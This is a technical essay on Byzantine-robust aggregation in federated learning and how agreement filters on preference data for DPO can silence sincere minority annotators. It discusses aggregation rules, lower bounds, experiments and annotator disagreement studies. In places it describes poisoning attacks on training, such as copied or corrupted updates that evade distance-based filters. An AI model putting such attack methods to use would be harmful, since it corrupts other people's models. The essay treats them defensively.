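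A group can lose its distinctive preference even when no single bloc opposes it. Suppose that speakers of ten languages mostly want the same things from a model, but each language group also has one distinctive preference that depends on a separate parameter. On each of these parameters, one group contributes a gradient of 1 and the other nine contribute 0. Averaging gives every distinctive preference a tenth of its full weight. The coordinate-wise median removes all ten, as does a trimmed mean with a tolerance of only 1.

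### What the robustness condition forces

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common standard for these rules. An aggregator A is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any set S of n − f of them,

‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

Here x̄ is the average of the updates in S, which stands for the set of honest clients. The condition covers every possible S because the server does not know who is honest. The left side is the squared distance between the aggregator's output and x̄. The right side is κ times the variance of the honest updates, so a small κ means the output stays close to x̄.

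Suppose n − f̂ of the updates are identical, and let S be that set. Its variance is zero, so the right side is zero for any κ. A rule with tolerance f̂ must therefore output exactly the shared value, whatever the other f̂ updates contain.

In the example with ten clients and a tolerance of 3, the output must be 0. If all ten clients are honest, the true average is 0.3 and the squared error is 0.09. The variance of the ten updates is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Measured against all ten clients, κ is therefore at least 0.09/0.21, or 3/7.

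Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove the general version. If f clients are actually bad and the tolerance f̂ is at least f, then

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

They also construct a rule whose κ is at most 84 times this bound. The constant is large, but the result shows that the best achievable κ grows with the tolerance in the same way the bound does.

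The unfiltered baseline for preference training is also a plain average. When every client is honest, κ limits how far a robust rule can move an update from that baseline. This distance is closely related to silencing as defined earlier. But κ describes the worst case, and the error on a real set of updates may be much smaller.

Further training does not remove the error. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a parameter's best value is −1 for f̂ honest clients and 0 for the rest, where f̂ is the tolerance. With ten honest clients and a tolerance of 3, the best compromise is −0.3. Training with small enough steps settles at 0 instead, because the seven clients in the majority send the same update every time.

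### The cost of setting the tolerance too high

For ten clients who are all honest, the lower bound on κ is 0.11 at a tolerance of 1, 0.25 at 2, 0.43 at 3 and 0.67 at 4. Setting the tolerance higher than the actual number of attackers can therefore lose more of what honest minorities contribute. Developers cannot adjust the tolerance of the two medians, which always guard against bad updates from almost half of the clients.

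Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10. They divided the images equally among 16 clients and combined the updates with a trimmed mean. The table shows the percentage of new images that the trained model classified correctly. "Different mixes" means the proportions of the ten image classes varied greatly between clients.

| Tolerance | No attackers, similar mixes | No attackers, different mixes | Four attackers, different mixes |
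|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 65.61 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 79.45 | 62.28 | 12.85 |
| 2 | 79.63 | 53.01 | 9.17 |
| 4 | 77.93 | 48.47 | 54.58 |
| 7 | 77.87 | 43.38 | 43.69 |

Even the highest tolerance lowered accuracy by less than three points when the clients had similar data, but it lowered accuracy by 22 points when their data differed, although nobody was attacking. Chen and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear which classes or clients lost the most.

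Setting the tolerance too low was worse. With four attackers and a tolerance below four, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. This is consistent with the theory, under which training can diverge if the tolerance is lower than the number of attackers. Developers who do not know how many attackers to expect therefore have good reason to choose a high tolerance, even though this hurts honest clients with unusual data.

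### Rare classes without attackers

The clearest evidence about rare groups comes from an experiment on handwritten digits in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020). The researchers made each successive digit class rarer than the one before and divided the images among 20 clients, none of them attackers. They gave every client the same mix of digits in one version and split the images by class in the other, so that different clients had different digits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

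| Rule | Same mix for every client | Images split by class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

When all workers had the same mix of digits, every rule came within about a percentage point of averaging's accuracy. When their mixes differed, Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. An accuracy of 80% understates this failure, because a classifier that knows three of the ten digits can score that high only if those digits also dominate the test images.

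In 2021, Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar failure even when the clients' data did not differ. They shuffled the images before dividing them among 16 clients, and each client computed its updates from one image at a time. Each digit was half as common as the one before, so the two most common made up 75% of the data. Accuracy with Krum and the two medians stopped at 75%. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit because they still used gradients from the rarer digits.

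This second experiment is closer to an agreement filter, which also works on gradients from single examples. The failure there came from the small batches. A larger batch contains a mixture of digits, so the clients' updates become more alike. But larger batches do not help when each client has only certain digits, because its batches still lack the others.

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, used the coordinate-wise median to train a detector of network attacks on ten clients with the same mix of data. With no privacy noise added to the updates, the detection rate for the worst-detected type of attack was 75% of the rate for the best-detected type. Under the strongest privacy setting, which adds the most noise, that ratio fell to 20%. The paper does not compare detection of rare attack types under the median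 with detection under plain averaging, so it provides little evidence about the harm the median itself does.

### Which hospitals lose influence

Robust aggregation can reduce a large participant's influence more than a small one's. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight ways of combining updates on medical data from real groups of four to six hospitals or regions. Several rules gave the least influence to whichever participant sent the most unusual updates. In a heart disease dataset, that was a Swiss hospital with 6% of the training data. In a breast cancer dataset and a skin lesion dataset, larger participants tended to have less influence than smaller ones. A widely spoken language could also lose influence if its gradients differ from those of the other languages.

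Weighting participants by the size of their data creates a different problem. In the skin lesion dataset, one centre had 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median, whether coordinate-wise or geometric, outputs that centre's update. Similarly, if English supplied more than half of a preference dataset, a median weighted by the number of pairs would give the other languages no weight, though a plain average would give each of them some.

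Malkani also separated the damage done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data. When the largest skin lesion centre sent corrupted updates, losing that centre's honest data lowered the accuracy of robust rules that count every centre equally by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points. The attack itself lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. Excluding a large contributor can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when the exclusion is justified.

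### Centred clipping

Centred clipping limits each update's influence but does not discard it. It starts from a reference point v, usually the combined update from the previous round, and computes

output = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Updates within a distance τ of the reference point v count in full. If an update is further away, the rule pulls it back to distance τ from v, keeping its direction from v the same. No client can therefore move the output by more than τ/n in one step.

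If v is 0 and τ is 0.5 in the earlier example, each of the three 1s counts as 0.5, and the output is 0.15, half the true average. The output is still 0.15 if those three clients each send a million instead. The rule therefore gives three honest dissenters the same influence as three attackers pushing in the same direction. Repeating the calculation, with each output as the next v, brings the result to about 0.21.

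An output of 0.15 violates (3, κ)-robustness, which requires an output of 0 here because seven updates are identical. Centred clipping with a fixed τ avoids the 3/7 lower bound only because it is not (3, κ)-robust. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a different guarantee, which holds when at most 10% of the clients are malicious and τ suits the spread of the honest updates.

Choosing τ is the main practical difficulty, because that spread is unknown to the server. A very large τ turns the rule into plain averaging, while a very small one gives distant updates little more influence than nearby ones. In the digit experiment without attackers, centred clipping scored 98.78%, as expected if it clipped very little. That result alone is not evidence of protection, but centred clipping also performed best in almost all of the 2021 paper's tests under attack.

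Clipping also reduces the influence of unusual participants. In Malkani's hospital data, it was among the rules that gave the most unusual participants the least influence. They still keep some, and the amount depends on the clipping threshold τ.

### Bucketing

Bucketing makes the updates more alike before a robust rule combines them. The server randomly divides the updates into small buckets, averages each bucket, and applies the median or another robust rule to those averages. It draws new buckets at every step, so an update from a client with unusual data is averaged with different updates each time and does not always stand out from the majority.

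When the same seven 0s and three 1s are split at random into five buckets of two, the three 1s land in different buckets two thirds of the time. The bucket averages are then 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the median is 0.5. Otherwise, two of the 1s share a bucket, three buckets average 0, and the median is 0. Over many steps the output averages about 0.33, close to the true average of 0.3.

In the digit experiment with split data, buckets of two raised accuracy from 89.90% to 93.27% for Krum, from 80.36% to 95.59% for the coordinate-wise median, and from 82.60% to 97.34% for the geometric median. The models began to learn the rarer digits. Bucketing adds negligible computation.

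Bucketing weakens protection against attackers, because one bad update corrupts its whole bucket. If the three unusual clients in the example were attackers each sending a million, the median would be half a million two thirds of the time. With ten clients in buckets of two, the median can withstand only two attackers. It also ignores two honest dissenters, since they can affect at most two of the five buckets. Again, the number of honest clients the method ignores equals the number of attackers it can withstand.

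Malkani points out that this makes bucketing hard to use with few participants. Four hospitals in buckets of two leave only two averages, too few to outvote even one bad bucket. Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing because its good results hold only on average over the random groupings, so an unlucky grouping can leave the server exposed.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose an alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no random grouping. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f̂ nearest neighbours, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results.

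With seven 0s, three 1s and a tolerance of 3, each update becomes the average of seven updates. The 0s stay at 0. Each 1 is averaged with the two other 1s and four 0s and becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. The median is still 0, as the robustness condition requires.

Mixing gives a minority larger than the tolerance some influence on the median. With six 0s and four 1s, mixing turns each 0 into 1/7 and each 1 into 4/7, which raises the median from 0 to 1/7, or about 0.14. The true average is 0.4, so the minority still loses most of its influence.

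For several standard rules, mixing reduces κ to the same order as the lower bound. Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them attackers, and very different data on each client. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks, in percent. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.03%.

| Rule | On its own | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
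|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |

These are large improvements in protection, but they do not show how well the models learned any particular group's data. Mixing also requires computing the distance between every two updates. This takes 45 comparisons for ten languages, but would take about 50 million comparisons of very long gradients for 10,000 preference pairs.

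### The error that remains

No rule can give honest dissenters their full influence and also exclude attackers who send the same updates. Suppose a server receives seven 0s and three 1s. The correct average is 0 if the 1s come from attackers and 0.3 if they come from honest participants. The updates are the same in both cases, so any fixed output is wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If a fraction δ of clients may be malicious and honest gradients differ from their average by up to ζ² in mean squared distance, then on some problems every method is left with a squared error proportional to δζ². *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates this permanent error from the error that shrinks with more training. It derives lower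 bounds for both and constructs methods that match them up to logarithmic factors.

The permanent error disappears if there are no attackers or if all honest clients have the same gradients. When there are attackers and honest clients' gradients differ, training a single model means trading off protection from attackers against including every honest client. This is one reason to consider personalised models.

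Karimireddy and colleagues also identify a more hopeful case, in which the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink towards zero as training progresses, so the clients agree more and more closely and attackers become easier to spot. If there are few enough attackers and the honest clients' differences are mild enough, training can reach the true optimum.

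Whether this applies to preferences depends on whether people disagree about the same responses. A large model can learn to answer formally in Korean and casually in English, because the prompts differ. But it cannot fully satisfy two people who give opposite labels to the same two responses. Under DPO, one person's gradient is proportional to σ(−m) and the other's to σ(m). These factors always add up to 1, so at least one of the gradients stays well above zero. A larger model does not solve this unless it also has information about which person is asking.

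### Robust rules for preferences

Some researchers have applied medians directly to human preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the model. They prove that one such annotator can make an existing method for combining diverse preferences perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

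The method estimates a separate reward function for each annotator, as a list of weights on features of the answers, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimate of those medians. Using medians discourages exaggeration because an annotator whose weight is already above the median cannot raise it by reporting an even higher weight.

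But the median also ignores strong preferences that are sincere. If three of ten annotators value correct dialect and seven are indifferent, the median weight on dialect is zero, however much the three care about it. Averaging would give dialect 30% of the average weight those three place on it. The method also requires knowing which annotator supplied each label, which many preference datasets don't record.

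Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any method that makes honesty every annotator's best strategy can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average reward, where k is the number of annotators. They avoid this limit by relaxing the honesty requirement slightly and assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Under their assumptions, their method approaches the best average reward as the numbers of annotators and examples grow.

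A majority vote is also a median, since the median of a set of 0s and 1s is the more common value. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (2026) uses majority votes from panels of annotators and notes that larger panels give more accurate labels, which is true under its assumption that all panel members have the same preferences. When preferences differ, the vote removes sincere minority choices along with careless errors. If 30% of annotators sincerely disagree with the rest, their choice becomes the label 30% of the time when one random person provides it, about 16% of the time with random panels of five, and under 2% with panels of 25.

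*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) addresses the wider question of how to combine preferences from different groups in federated training.

### How far the results apply to agreement filters

Of robust aggregation's assumptions, the one about outliers carries over most directly to preference filtering. The 2023 survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* describes defences that exclude updates far from the overall direction. These defences rely on honest clients having similar data, so the survey calls them unsuitable when clients' data differ. An agreement filter applies nearly the same test to preference pairs.

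*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) draws a similar inference from a preference dataset. It classed some pairs as robust and found that a reward model trained only on those led to better results than one trained on all the pairs. It concluded that the full dataset contained noise. But average results could also improve if some of the discarded pairs were sincere minority choices.

Unusual updates are also an unreliable sign of attack. According to *Fairis* (2026), an attacker can make a model less fair while keeping both the model's accuracy and the attacker's updates close to normal, and distance-based rules do not detect this. In an experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, a fifth of the clients were attackers that copied one honest client. When clients had different data, accuracy was 92.73% with plain averaging but 64.27% with the coordinate-wise median and 37.33% with Krum. By the same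 reasoning, a campaign that submitted many copies of an existing opinion could pass an agreement filter and might pull the consensus gradient towards that opinion.

The lower bound does not apply to ConGrad, which fails the robustness condition because one very long gradient can dominate its consensus. A filter that ranked all pairs in one pool could still produce the same outcome as the seven-to-three example. Per-group quotas prevent that outcome for whole languages, but not for dissenters within a language.

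There is also less reason to choose a high tolerance for preference data. A malicious client in federated learning can send a vector of any size, whereas an annotator can only choose which response to prefer, and DPO limits how strongly that choice affects the update because σ(−m) never exceeds 1. Random labelling errors also do limited damage, because at the start of training they weaken the expected average gradient without changing its direction. Attackers who carefully choose which labels to reverse are more dangerous, but keeping only half of the pairs as a routine precaution is hard to justify by analogy with federated learning.

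A client's update averages over many examples, which removes some of the random noise, so a persistently unusual client probably has unusual data. A single pair's gradient is much noisier, so a filter applied to individual pairs will make more mistakes about which ones are wrong than one applied to clients.

Finally, every image in the digit experiments had a correct answer. A model can learn to recognise a rare digit without misreading a common one, so plain averaging could serve every group well. The closest equivalent is a minority preference that the majority is indifferent to, such as the correct use of a dialect. Where two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, the digit results are a poor guide to how much worse a filter would do than plain averaging.

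## Whether a gradient can tell sincere dissent from a mistaken label

Under DPO, a gradient cannot distinguish sincere dissent from a mistaken label. The gradient of a preference pair depends on the prompt, the two responses, the label and the current model, but not on why the annotator chose that label. If one person marks response b as better by mistake and another does so out of conviction, both labels produce the same gradient, so an agreement filter treats them the same. Distinguishing them requires information that most preference datasets leave out, such as who gave each label and whether that person would give it again.

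### Opposite labels, opposite gradients

Take two responses to the same prompt, a and b, and let m be the model's current margin for a over b. Let v stand for ∇log π(a|x) − ∇log π(b|x), the direction of parameter change that makes a more likely relative to b. The DPO gradient for each possible label is then

- a preferred: −β · σ(−m) · v
- b preferred: +β · σ(m) · v

The gradients for a pair under its two possible labels point in exactly opposite directions, and only their lengths can differ. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 1/2 when training starts, so the two gradients are then exact negatives of each other. *ROPO* (2024) warns that DPO's extra weight on labels that contradict the model can amplify the effect of wrong labels. The extra weight amplifies sincere dissent in the same way.

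*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the gradient for a label that records a proportion instead of a single choice. If a share p of annotators prefers response a, one common version of this gradient is −β(p − σ(m))v. The annotators' labels affect only the number that multiplies v, no matter how many people judge the pair or what their reasons are.

If the gradient for preferring a has a cosine of 0.3 with the consensus gradient, the gradient for preferring b has a cosine of −0.3. A filter that drops labels with negative cosines therefore keeps every label on one side of a contested pair and none on the other. Which side it keeps depends mostly on the rest of the dataset, because the consensus gradient comes mostly from other pairs. Suppose most annotators prefer short answers, but nine out of ten choose the longer answer to a request for a recipe.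 The other pairs push the consensus towards brevity, so the filter may keep the one label for the short recipe and drop the nine for the long one.

A filter that keeps a fixed fraction of labels can also keep or drop both sides of a disagreement. If two opposing labels have cosines of 0.05 and −0.05, the filter drops both when its cutoff is 0.1 and keeps both when its cutoff is −0.1.

Careless mistakes and sincere dissent do leave different patterns over many labels. Random mistakes by an annotator who shares the majority's preferences shorten that person's average gradient without changing its direction, as in the earlier example of reversed labels. The average gradient of a careful annotator with different preferences points in a different direction. Telling them apart requires knowing who gave each label. Even then, cosine similarity would be the wrong test because it ignores length. Given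 enough labels, the careless annotator would appear to agree fully with the consensus, and the sincere dissenter would look like the problem.

### Asking the same person again

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what different kinds of feedback can reveal about a comparison. They define three quantities:

- μ is the share of people choosing a minus the share choosing b.
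- τ measures lasting disagreement. It is the variance between people in their average answer, counting a as +1 and b as −1.
- α is the share of answers that would have been "no preference" or something similar if the form had allowed it.

Anonymous choices between two responses reveal only μ. Any α up to 1 − |μ|, combined with any τ up to 1 − α − μ², fits the same data.

In the earlier example, nine people in ten chose a, so μ is 0.8. One explanation is that a tenth of people always prefer b, which makes τ equal to 0.36. Another is that everybody prefers a but picks b a tenth of the time through carelessness, which makes τ zero. No quantity of anonymous labels can decide between these explanations, but a second label from the same people can. Two different people disagree 18% of the time in either case. If the dissent is sincere, people never contradict themselves, and if it is carelessness,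 they contradict themselves 18% of the time too. In general,

disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ/2

A developer can average this difference over thousands of comparisons, so a few repeated labels on each would show how much of a dataset's disagreement persists. Judging a single comparison takes many more labels. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues gave each comparison 512 anonymous labels and up to 64 repeated ones. They also needed labels from people who were free to abstain, because repeated labels alone cannot distinguish carelessness from having no preference.

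The formula assumes that people's first answers don't influence their second. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which found 68% agreement, hid participants' earlier answers. Participants were less consistent when they had called a response only "slightly better", and the researchers dropped those comparisons from their model tests. On a question that splits the population evenly, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time. If people also contradicted themselves 32% of the time on such a question, a little over a third of the disagreement between people would be lasting.

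Annotators' consistency can also be checked across similar prompts, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They used two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale, and counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 such pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

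Excluding the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Part of that gap may come from how consistency is measured, because an annotator who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

A consistency check compares each annotator's labels with one another, so a dissenter with stable views passes it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which suggests that such a check would not simply remove one social group. They leave open whether the check would improve a trained model. It would also miss people who consistently misunderstand the task. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive,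 both can be consistent while answering different questions.

### Linking labels to annotators

Anonymous labels also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of choices favour a. Under the Bradley–Terry model, everybody might mildly prefer a, with a reward difference of 0.4, or three quarters of people might prefer a by 1.4 while the rest prefer b by 6. In the second case, the average reward is higher for b. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that without information about annotators, no method can reliably learn which response has the higher average reward, even from unlimited data.

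They also show that an improvement requires little extra information. If a dataset identifies pairs of labels that came from the same person, even on different prompts, a developer can estimate how much reward differences vary between people. Adding a term for that variance to DPO's formula for the probability of each choice gives a better approximation to the average reward.

In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, as in the example of medium-length summaries, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The correction does not require deciding whether a particular label is a mistake, but it is only approximate. The researchers' exact alternatives are to train on unanimous labels or to learn a separate reward model for each type of user.

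### Offering more than two responses

Another possibility is to change the question annotators are asked. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) studies people whose preference types are unknown and who each make a single anonymous choice. It assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite set, every choice between two responses splits 50–50, which is the same data a population with no preferences would produce.

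Choices among three responses can distinguish these populations. Suppose the responses are formal, neutral and casual, with formality scores of 1, 0 and −1, and each person's weight on formality is either 2 or −2. The table shows how often people choose each response.

| Population | Formal | Neutral | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a preference | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half prefer formal, half prefer casual | 44% | 12% | 44% |

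Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from econometrics that choices among at least three options are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires unlimited data, enough variation in the responses' features, no connection between people's tastes and the responses they see, and a distribution of weights without too many extreme values. The distribution can also be recovered from choices between two responses if each person makes enough of them, but the number required grows with the number of features.

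The practical gain was small in their experiment, which simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites. An algorithm that fits latent types predicted the opposite types' choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy from two-way data. With three-way data, it reached 58.4% for both. Models trained with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way data than with two-way data.

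Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give a stricter condition for data in which people rank several responses. They show that when there are k latent types, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses cannot always identify the types. Two types therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and three types need at least six.

Their example has two types of equal size. One ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, D, C. Suppose the types had instead ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of any three of the responses would look the same in both cases. They would show that people are divided over A and B, and also over C and D, but not whether the people who prefer A also prefer C. In a synthetic test, sorting people into three or four types using two-way comparisons worked no better than guessing, while longer rankings recovered the types.

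This does not contradict the theorem about three-way choices, because the assumptions differ. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that known features connect the responses, so a taste for formality affects every choice in which formality varies. The *MoPLEx* result does not require such a connection, so each type can have any score for each response. Real preferences probably lie in between. Under either set of assumptions, an ordinary preference pair without an annotator identity is not enough to identify the types. Even knowing the types would not let a filter tell sincere dissent from a mistaken label, since someone whose type usually prefers a may still have chosen b sincerely.

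### Why annotators disagree

Many disagreements have a recognisable cause. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref (10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs), two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. After excluding cases with only slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

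The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

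The last row covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered unimportant. Over 75% of all disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The researchers inferred these causes from the text and agreed only moderately about them. They did not ask the annotators to judge the pairs again. An annotator who chose the shorter of two answers may consistently prefer short answers or may have been in a hurry.

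Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, use "error" only for labels given for invalid reasons, such as misread instructions or an accidental click, and treat other disagreement as legitimate. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, and urge developers to publish each annotator's labels.

Standard training handles contested pairs badly even without a filter. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models predicted about as strong a preference on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label instead of majority votes.

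### A test with 1,095 participants

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025, published at AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues used the same human ratings to compare ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people, about half from the United States and half from Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 27,375 ratings in total.

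The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a language model without safety training so that participants would see some offensive text. German participants read translations that a native speaker had checked. The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* reports that the researchers removed about a quarter of their initial recruits for failing attention checks, answering too quickly or giving uniform ratings. This screening makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the remaining differences.

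Each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs had about three raters, and the raters differed in 85.3% of cases. That figure counts even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". Some differences followed demographic lines:

- Men rated responses as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated them as 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
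- Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than the youngest adults did.

Random mistakes would not produce such patterns. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their toxicity ratings scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on a reliability scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A quota for each demographic group would therefore have the same gap as a quota for each language.

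Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the results. The groups' differences carried over to the trained models, though the effects were small. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

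The researchers then trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings and varied how they handled disagreement. The table shows how much the models' toxicity changed from before training.

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

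Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and by about six times as much as requiring full agreement. Some of this difference probably comes from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while the other methods give at most one for each of the 1,761 pairs, and requiring full agreement gives only about 260. With around three raters and five possible answers, some pairs also have no majority.

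Majority voting did little better than using a single rater, while averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating. Both methods leave one rating per pair, so the number of ratings is unlikely to fully explain why keeping them all did better than majority voting. A single dissenting rater shifts an average but often leaves a majority vote unchanged.

The study is good evidence against assuming that disagreement is mostly noise. It is weaker evidence about whether filtering silences minorities, because lower toxicity may not be what every dissenting rater wanted, and the researchers did not measure how well each method preserved each group's preferences. They also did not test a gradient filter. Requiring full agreement is similar to using a very strict gradient filter, but it requires several people's ratings of the same response, which a gradient filter does not need.

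### When mistakes are the main problem

Some labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 6.1% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which come from a language model, are noisy. Its estimate for PKU-SafeRLHF, which has both human and machine labels, is 1.4%. These rates are far below the disagreement rates in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but the datasets differ and a noise estimate depends on what counts as a correct label.

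Training methods that allow for wrong labels can help considerably. In simulations, the method proposed in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) had a relative error 0.25 lower than DPO's when labels were reversed at random, and 0.14 lower when the reversals depended on features of the responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO gets worse quickly as the share of reversed labels grows, while several robust methods are less affected. Random noise sometimes does less damage, as in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), where corrupting 25% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 84.3% to 80.4%.

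One of the robust methods, rDPO, shows what happens when such a method meets sincere dissent. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being reversed, and that ε is below one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

[ (1 − ε) · loss(c, r) − ε · loss(r, c) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Here loss(c, r) is the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, and loss(r, c) is the loss for the opposite label. The guide suggests that ε is usually between 0.05 and 0.2.

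Suppose ε is 0.1 and nine people out of ten prefer a. The corrected losses then sum to exactly the loss for ten people who all prefer a. This is the right result if the tenth person made a mistake, but if that person was sincere, rDPO removes the dissent as completely as a filter that deletes the label. A larger minority keeps some of its weight. With seven people for a and three for b, the correction reduces the minority's weight from 30% to 25%, whereas a filter on the sign of agreement would remove one side.

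Developers cannot learn which case applies from the experiments with robust training, because the researchers created the noise themselves. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, tests its method after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of pairs. The swapped labels are therefore wrong, except where the original label was already an error.

Sincere dissent is hardest to tell from mislabeling when the mislabeling follows a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to response length, so that shorter responses appeared better. With at least 20% of labels reversed, a method that explicitly models noise did worse than ordinary DPO, while the paper's own method remained the best. But annotators who sincerely preferred short answers could produce the same labels, so on real data, a method that removed this pattern might be correcting a bias or suppressing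 a preference.

Developers could check whether a filter is removing mistakes or sincere preferences by asking annotators to judge some of the discarded pairs and some of the kept pairs again. If annotators reverse their discarded labels much more often than their kept ones, the filter is finding mistakes. If they reverse both equally often, it is probably removing preferences. With 500 pairs of each kind and retest agreement near 68%, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points.

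## Reweighting a shared model towards worse-served groups

An agreement filter downweights the examples that fit the rest of the data worst. Several methods instead keep one model for everybody but give more weight to the groups it currently serves badly. They don't check whether a group's high loss comes from sincere dissent or bad labels, so they amplify both.

### Fairness objectives in federated learning

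Ordinary federated training lowers the clients' average loss. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, consider a model that may later serve a different mix of people from the one that supplied the data. They look for the model that minimises

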